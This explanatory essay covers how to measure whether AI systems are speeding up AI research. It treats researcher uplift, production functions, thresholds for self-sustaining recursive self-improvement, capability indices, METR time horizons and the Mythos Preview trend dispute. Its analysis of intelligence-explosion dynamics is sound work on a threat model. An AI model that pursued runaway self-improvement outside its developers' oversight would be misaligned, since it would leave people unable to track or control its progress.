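Without AI, this week's work would take 30 × 1.25 + 10 × 10 = 137.5 hours, which suggests an uplift of 3.4. But with AI, the work she used to do in a week would take 38 / 1.25 + 2 / 10 = 30.6 hours, which suggests an uplift of only 1.3. Both calculations use the same speedup for each task and differ only in the mix of tasks. If she chooses her tasks sensibly, her true uplift lies between the two, because the extra tools are worth something, but less than the time they would have taken without AI. Economists face the same problem when they measure inflation, because people buy more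 of whatever has become cheaper.

Every method in use is vulnerable to this problem. Survey respondents think of the tasks they did recently, and code counts rise when people choose projects that need a lot of code. In a sample of eight code changes from one METR employee, work that would not have happened without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time needed to do everything by hand. A randomised trial would have the problem even if developers held back no tasks, because those who are used to agents draw up their task lists with agents in mind. In METR's second trial, the tasks developers held back biased the result in the opposite direction, so it is unclear whether the result is too high or too low overall.

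Speed can also understate the gain when AI lets someone do more valuable work that they couldn't do before. METR therefore recommends that companies ask about value rather than speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of relying on each employee's own estimate. It also suggests offering people money to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of those who accept. The median respondent to its survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI, but the question was hypothetical.

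A developer could also estimate the lower figure in the example directly. It could pick a random sample of research tasks from its 2024 records and have current staff do similar ones with current agents. The new tasks would have to differ enough from the old ones that the agents couldn't copy solutions from the codebase, and staff would have to record how long each task took them, including time spent checking the agents' work.

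## How much does a faster researcher speed up AI progress?

A developer could know its uplift exactly and still not know how much faster its models were improving. In the opening example, an uplift of 1.5 gave an acceleration factor of only 1.1. That calculation used Cotra's rule that the pace of finding compute multipliers rises with the square root of uplift. The rule is a special case of a research production function, a formula that relates new multipliers to the labour and experiment compute used to find them. Other versions of the formula give very different acceleration factors for the same uplift.

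### The research production function

Let Q be the product of all the compute multipliers a developer has found so far, L its research labour and E its experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a formula equivalent to this one:

growth rate of Q = θ × F(E, L)^λ / Q^h

F combines labour and compute into a single quantity, research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent h measures how much harder it gets to find ideas as multipliers accumulate. If h is zero, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement, but if h is positive, effort must keep growing to maintain the same rate of improvement.

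The exponent λ is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. AI could increase this duplication. The computer scientist Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and argues that researchers who all use similar models will tend towards similar ideas.

The simplest choice for F is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists also use for firms:

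F = E^(1−w) × L^w

The weight w measures how strongly labour affects research effort. At w = 0.5, doubling labour alone raises effort by 41%, and doubling both inputs doubles it. A researcher with an uplift of 4 supplies four times as much labour (L), which doubles research effort, as in Cotra's square-root rule.

### When experiment compute holds labour back

Suppose a team has enough chips to run ten experiments a week, and agents raise the number it can design from ten to forty. If every idea needs its own test of a fixed size, thirty designs go untested each week and the team learns nothing extra. But the researchers could use their spare time to replace some compute with labour, by picking the ten most promising designs, testing some ideas on smaller models, or finding bugs before a faulty run wastes compute.

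The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far this can go. The constant-elasticity form of F includes it explicitly:

F = [(1−w) × E^((σ−1)/σ) + w × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Economists call the two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, because plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1, and the scarcer one limits the result. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows but experiment compute doesn't, with w = 0.5.

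| σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 9 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4 | 30 | No limit |

Whether σ is 0.8 or 2 makes little difference at an uplift of 4, but an almost sixfold difference at an uplift of 100. Several values of σ could therefore fit a developer's current data well, leaving it unable to predict how much far better agents would speed up its progress.

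### Estimates from four developers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a developer minimizes its costs, a 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages raises its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. They estimated this relationship with a regression on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The baseline version uses the amount of research compute and gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and developers bought so many more that compute's share of research spending grew. Firms behave this way when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one.

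The alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models. It therefore measures compute as the number of such experiments a developer can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. Models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that labour couldn't replace them. This version gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

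The same spending records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how compute is measured. Counting calculations suggests that faster researchers can speed up progress with almost no new chips, while counting frontier-sized experiments suggests that they can barely speed it up.

The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, even though the alternative version is supposed to measure how that number responds to prices. It also means that the version's very close fit is weak evidence for it, because the same training-compute figures appear on both sides of the regression.

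The ratio is in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. An error in the ratio could badly distort the estimates if it changed over time, but would do no harm if it were the same factor every year.

The baseline estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, with a standard error of 0.67, so σ could easily be below 1. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, which makes labour and compute mild complements. They nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Both later joined seven other economists in writing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings "inconclusive". It suggests giving research teams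 randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Ideas get harder to find

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results in farming, medicine, computer chips and other fields, and found falling research productivity almost everywhere. For example, the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms also find that progress gets harder.

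This doesn't mean that research pays off badly. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. That ratio is the return to research, r. In the production function it equals λ/h, and when the pace of progress is steady anyone can calculate it from two growth rates:

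r = growth rate of Q / growth rate of research effort

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues assume that Q, staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year, which gives r = 1. Each tripling of the multipliers then takes three times as much effort as the one before. They also list estimates of Q's growth ranging from 2.5× a year for pretraining at the largest scale to 10× a year for all stages of development. With the same growth in effort, the lowest and highest of these would give r = 0.8 and r = 2.1.

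The growth in research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large that share is now. If it is substantial, research effort has grown much faster than threefold a year and r is lower.

### The uplift needed to double progress

Cotra's calculation runs backwards, from a doubling of overall progress to the uplift that would explain it. It has three steps.

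Cotra first works out how much faster the multipliers must grow. In the opening example, where multipliers normally supplied half of the growth, they had to grow at three times their old pace. If they normally supplied two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. She considers 2.5 to 3 a reasonable range, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

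The next step converts a faster pace of finding multipliers into labour. In the Cobb-Douglas form, with no extra experiment compute:

uplift = (increase in the pace of multipliers)^(1/w)

With Cotra's equal weights, the uplift is the square of the increase, between 4 and 9. The answer changes greatly with the weight.

| Increase in the pace of multipliers | w = 1/3 | w = 1/2 | w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
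| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | 16 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 5.2 |

The lower weight has some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that share as the weight, as in growth accounting, doubling progress would take an uplift of 8 to 27. But developers can't always buy as many chips as they want, so their cost shares are only a rough guide.

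The elasticity matters even more. At w = 0.5 and σ = 2, an uplift of 3.3 to 6.1 would double overall progress. At the same w and σ = 0.5, no uplift would double it, because research effort can never quite double, however fast the researchers become.

The last step accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. It raises Cotra's estimate to about 10 after several months of faster progress, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. The production function shows how large this increase can be. Take r = 1, w = 0.5 and λ = 1, and suppose multipliers grow 9× a year instead of 3×, doubling their exponential growth rate. After six months, the developer's multipliers are √3 ≈ 1.7 times what they would have been at the old rate. Sustaining the faster rate then requires 1.7 times as much research effort, which takes three times as much labour, so the necessary uplift rises from 4 to 12.

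| Increase in the pace of multipliers | Return to research (r) | Uplift at the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

So Cotra's figure of 10 fits the bottom of her range much better than the top. At the top of the range, keeping progress doubled for even six months requires an uplift far above what developers have reported, unless diminishing returns are weak or labour has more weight than compute. If progress at a developer has doubled for a year mostly because of AI, at least one of the more pessimistic assumptions in the table is probably wrong.

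Cotra notes that the figure is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift from internal models that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. This agreement only weakly supports either number, because reasonable inputs to the formula give anything from about 3 to several hundred, and staff reports of uplift tend to be too high.

### When the feedback sustains itself

Uplift has so far been treated as a fixed number, but better models should raise it. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In principle, this would not require full automation of research. Full automation would also not guarantee it, since new ideas could become harder to find or a shortage of compute could slow progress.

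They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

r × p × 6.5 > 1

Here p is the proportional rise in research effort from a model one index point better, and 6.5 is the number of points a developer gains when its effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). With r = 1, the condition requires p to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if moving from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

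Nobody has measured p directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave no uplift with 3.7 Sonnet and the full fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey with Opus 4.8. That is about 9% per point, compounded, so feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

That comparison mixes two quantities, as they partly acknowledge. The 9% describes labour, while the 15% threshold applies to research effort, which also depends on compute. If labour and compute are weighted equally, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, and p falls to about 4%. But if Q grows 10× a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%. The average over 16 points also hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think p has been rising. In a note published by METR, two of them wrote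 that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

Even if feedback passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose two steps of a training run each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute to a tenth reduces the total to 55%, a multiplier of 1.8. Cutting it to zero gives a multiplier of only 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates until the step that agents can't improve uses most of the compute.

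METR ran an experiment on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Other evidence suggests that many past multipliers work well only in very large training runs, so even a large number of new ideas might achieve little until a developer had enough training compute to use them.

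Whitfill and Wu consider a more extreme case, in which AI can fully replace researchers and a developer has a fixed stock of chips. Every multiplier then lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when r is above 1. If σ is 1, labour's weight, w, reduces the feedback, so growth becomes explosive when w × r is above 1. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits progress, and growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible. This last condition may be too strict, because a multiplier also lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given capability. But that doesn't help if researchers need to experiment on models as large as the newest ones and those keep growing.

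Broader models can be more favourable to an explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes other research sectors and the revenue from better AI, which funds further research. In one of its simulations, output goes to infinity within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord adds that such growth is possible only if the time for one trip around the loop quickly shrinks towards zero, a condition that such models tend to leave out. A large pretraining run currently takes months, so developers would have to shorten that step enormously or improve their models without it.

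### Is the feedback far too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and illustrates the loop's strength with the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Naam expects very rapid AI progress, but no sudden explosion soon.

If k is the loop's strength, then k = r × p × 6.5 and the threshold is k = 1. Naam's claim then means that k is between 0.1 and 0.2. With r = 1, equal weights and the same 16 index points, those values correspond to an uplift between about 1.6 and 2.7. Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic in early 2026 was 1.55, and Kwa's estimate was about 2.5. The available evidence from that period therefore supports Naam's range, although with r = 2.1 the loop would have to be only about 2.4 to 4.8 times stronger to reach the threshold.

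A weaker loop can still speed up progress a great deal. Each unit of progress leads to k further units, which lead to k² more, and so on. If staff and compute keep growing at their old rates and k stays constant, the lasting acceleration factor is:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

| Strength of the loop (k) | Lasting acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
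| 1 | No limit |

Feedback at half the self-sustaining strength would therefore permanently double the pace of progress, which is enough to reach Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Feedback at 80% of that strength would match the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. Developers could reach both thresholds even if an intelligence explosion is impossible.

Naam's article also argues that there were no signs of acceleration, but this is out of date for at least one developer. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's pace at about twice the earlier rate. If that pace lasts and AI is the main cause, k is probably closer to 0.5 than to 0.2, and the loop would need to be only about twice as strong to sustain itself.

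One year of doubled progress can't establish this, because a single large rise in uplift would also double the pace for a while, until ideas became harder to find and progress slowed again. Evidence of such a slowdown would favour Naam. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

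### From uplift to progress, and back

Someone who knows a developer's uplift can estimate its acceleration factor fairly well, at least in the short run. With equal weights and multipliers normally supplying half of all progress:

acceleration factor = 0.5 + 0.5 × √uplift

An uplift of 4 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, and an uplift of 12 by a factor of 2.2, so a threefold difference in uplift becomes a difference of less than 50% in progress. Changing labour's weight to a third or two thirds changes the 2.2 to 1.6 or 3.1, so the production function adds more uncertainty here than the surveys do.

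Working backwards from acceleration to uplift magnifies errors. METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration at Anthropic was 1.5 to 2.8. If AI labour caused all of the acceleration, the same formula gives an uplift of 4 to 21, before any allowance for harder ideas or a different weight. An observed doubling is good evidence that researchers' uplift is well above 2, but it can't show whether the uplift is 5 or 50.

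A developer whose models improve at the old rate may still have a large uplift. At σ = 0.5, an uplift of 9 produces an acceleration factor of only 1.4, and at σ = 0 it produces no acceleration. Progress could jump as soon as the company got more chips for experiments, because its researchers would already be far more productive. So a developer with high uplift whose progress hasn't sped up should report how long its experiments are delayed by a lack of compute.

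Conversely, if σ = 0.5, faster researchers alone could not push the acceleration factor above 1.5. A confirmed factor of 2 would therefore be evidence against the view that labour can't replace frontier-sized experiments, and better evidence than 27 observations of company spending. It would not be conclusive, because agents can also rewrite experimental code so that the same chips run more experiments. That raises E rather than L, and would speed up progress even if labour could not replace any compute.

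## Do capability scores show that progress has sped up?

Confirming that the rate of progress has doubled requires measuring how fast models improved before and after the change. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, works poorly for this because the best models soon solve nearly all of it and their scores stop rising. Researchers have built two kinds of scale that cover a wider range of ability. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete take humans.

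### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI connects them with this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which controls how quickly scores change with ability around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

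| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the older benchmark and 27% on the newer one, so the newer one is 10 points harder. Model B has only taken the newer benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty and 20 points above model A. With enough overlaps like this, Epoch AI can place a model from 2022 and a model from 2025 on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

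The fit uses no data on release dates or training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that abilities nevertheless rose in a straight line over time. It proposed using the index to detect rapid acceleration caused by automated research.

Developers can distort the scores by publishing only their best results. Epoch AI limits this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. That doesn't help if a developer trains its models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make them look more capable than they are.

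### How much is a point worth?

All the expected scores would stay the same if we added 50 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice doesn't affect an acceleration factor. If a developer's pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, it would also double on a scale with different anchors.

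The acceleration factor depends on whether points are the same size all the way up the scale. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere, but this follows from the formula it chose. An analyst could stretch the top of the scale, adjust the formula to match, and predict the same scores. Progress would then appear to speed up as models reached the stretched part.

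When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, a series of models that gained 10 points a year would go from one-hour tasks to four-hour tasks in the first year and to 16-hour tasks in the second. Its pace would be constant in points and in doublings, but its yearly gain in hours would quadruple, from 3 to 12. Benchmark scores alone can't show which scale is right.

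Effective compute is the most natural unit for research speed. The previous section used an estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds 6.5 index points. At that rate, Anthropic's old pace of 13.6 points a year corresponds to about eightfold annual growth in effective compute. This is close to the ninefold growth in its policy's example, although a point on Anthropic's index may not be the same size as a point on Epoch AI's. If the relationship stays constant, doubling the points per year means doubling the pace in the sense of Anthropic's policy. But if each new point takes less effective compute than the last, the points per year will rise even when effective compute keeps growing at the same pace.

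### Measuring ability in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each task to the model six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. If a model succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 24-hour tasks, its time horizon is two hours.

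The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows the code. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

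METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In early 2026 it replaced some flawed tasks and added longer ones. Using the new results, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, which is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

These doublings, like the points on an index, may not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time a task takes humans doubles. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. A model therefore needs far less improvement to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from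 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If horizons grew at the same percentage rate through both ranges, the models' underlying ability must have improved faster in the later one.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR can locate the 50% point only if it has enough tasks that a model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 failed so few that its estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra adds that METR had often guessed, rather than measured, how long its longest tasks take humans. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's staff urged people not to treat the latest results as definitive.

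The success rate that METR picks also matters more near the top of its range of task lengths. Todd points out that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was slightly above the trend, but its 80% horizon was on the trend or just below it. The 80% horizon was only about an hour, and METR has many more tasks of that length, so some of the apparent leap at 50% was probably noise.

Small choices in the analysis can also change the measured trend. METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. An error that affects new models more than old ones changes the slope of the trend, so it can create or hide an apparent acceleration. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

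The long-run trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different treatments of the human times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double. The check couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the human times on those tasks would be too short, so the newest models' horizons would also be too short and the trend would understate recent progress.

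### The break in 2024

The clearest acceleration in these measures began before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Epoch AI's later test of eight curves, described earlier, is also relevant to this break. One of the curves used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Several bent upwards, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. For the ECI, Epoch AI started with scores up to June 2024, then added one model at a time and repeated the test until it had included them all.

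The separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't show whether the pace has settled or is still rising.

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train with automatic rewards because a computer can check the answers. Their results agree partly because they share this bias.

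The April break comes before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch AI's list, in September 2024. A jump in scores that September could explain the earlier date. Suppose the ECI rose 8 points a year before September and 15 afterwards, and reasoning models also brought a jump of about 3 points that month. A line that is allowed to bend but not to jump would have to bend about five months early to fit the later scores.

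How large the acceleration looks also depends on which years count as normal. The table follows the record score in the same list.

| Period | Record at the start | Record at the end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to March 2023 | GPT-3.5, 118.6 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 7.2 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4, 125.8 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | 1.4 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | 16.6 |

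Progress from April 2024 was 2.3 times as fast as in the first period and 12 times as fast as in the second. Epoch AI's trend lines average over these changes in pace, but the old scores are also uncertain. The interval for GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7, a range wider than a year of progress at the recent pace.

AI systems doing research can't have caused this break, whatever its exact size. METR's trial found that AI still slowed experienced developers down in early 2025. People probably found a productive new way to use compute, by training models with reinforcement learning and letting them reason for longer before answering. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double without AI doing the research, so a second break in 2026 needs separate evidence about its cause. The baseline for Anthropic's threshold should also be the faster pace after the 2024 break, because using the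 years before 2024 would count this human discovery as an effect of automation.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a 5.8-point gap between Claude Mythos Preview and the company's old trend line, a possible second break. Anthropic calculates its own index, the AECI, using Epoch AI's method but a different set of benchmarks, some of them internal.

Anthropic measures acceleration with a slope ratio. It picks a break point, fits one line to its record-setting models before that point and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was 1.86 or 4.28, depending on the break point.

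With so few models, the ratio depends heavily on release dates. Suppose Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old trend line. Mythos Preview's score would then be 8.1 points higher, and it came out only two months later, when the old pace would have added 2.3 points. That is a rate of 49 points a year, or 3.6 times the old pace. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.8.

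The gap equals about five months of progress at the old pace. It could be a one-time jump from an unusually large training run, which Todd considers one of the most likely explanations. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model was about five times as large. Under the conversion used above, training with 2.4 times as much effective compute as the trend implied would explain the whole gap, but the developer could not keep repeating such an increase.

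Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only one point above the old line. That seemed to support this reading, but Anthropic had little time to use Mythos Preview in developing Opus 4.7, so we can't tell from its score whether the stronger model would speed up later research. The slope ratio uses only record scores, so it counts a surprisingly good model like Mythos Preview in full but ignores an ordinary, lower-scoring one that follows it, like Opus 4.7.

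To explain the jump, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the models available at the time. It kept the details secret, so outsiders couldn't check its conclusion.

The other dispute was over Epoch AI's public index, on which outside estimates put Mythos Preview close to the trend. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a way to test such explanations. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the full index but recalculates each model's ability from the benchmarks in one field, such as software engineering. A model that had improved mainly at coding would score further above the trend on the coding version than on the full one.

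However, a reader of Todd's article pointed out that the outside estimates were Anthropic's own scores converted to Epoch AI's scale, rather than independent measurements. The conversion let people compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. The two charts therefore differed mainly in the trend they used for comparison. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, 4 points less than Gemini 3 Pro from the same month. If Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, Mythos Preview could easily be ahead of the company's own trend while the industry's best score rose at its usual pace.

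The conversion may also have contained an error. Todd had heard that Anthropic assigned the score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June version. The October version scores 134.1 on Epoch AI's scale. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched a 15.9-point gap to 20 points, which would inflate every slope by 26%. This would make Mythos Preview look too good next to other companies' models, but it would not change Anthropic's slope ratio, because the error would inflate both slopes equally.

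METR's time horizon couldn't settle the dispute because the longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours, while Todd estimated from Anthropic's scores that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours. Later releases were more informative. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone were still consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, but that this explanation no longer fit once METR included unreleased models in its November assessment.

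### Work that is hard to score

METR extended its tests to include much longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update also describes the models' abilities as increasingly hard to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

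That is about the same pace as in 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' compute and they could no longer scale it up so quickly. Neither that slowdown nor a clear second acceleration has appeared. This is consistent with a faster pace at Anthropic, because the trend covers several developers, and a doubling time fitted to years of models would respond slowly to a recent change.

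Most of the tests cover work a computer can check, and making the tasks longer doesn't change that. Choosing a research direction is harder to check because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. That delay also makes the skill hard to train with reinforcement learning. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, OpenAI found that models performed worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

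Capability scores could therefore overstate how quickly models are improving at research as a whole. They may still give useful warning, since agents that are good only at coding can speed up the parts of research that depend on it. Models are also getting better at judgement. METR rated the best evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But these ratings only rank the models, and nobody can calculate an acceleration factor from two grades without knowing how far apart they are. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

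## Is pretraining loss a better measure of the pace?

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Unlike capability scores, it doesn't require anyone to write tasks that the best models still fail or to grade the answers. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, and METR calculated that the losses had started to fall about seven times as fast as before.

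### How loss works

During pretraining, a model reads text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these logarithms over all the tokens in the test text. Here two models predict the same four tokens:

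| Correct token | Model A's probability | Its contribution | Model B's probability | Its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Second | 25% | 1.39 | 40% | 0.92 |
| Third | 80% | 0.22 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Loss (average) | | 1.15 | | 0.79 |

Researchers also call this number log-perplexity, because e raised to it is the perplexity, which is 3.2 for model A and 2.2 for model B. Model A's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

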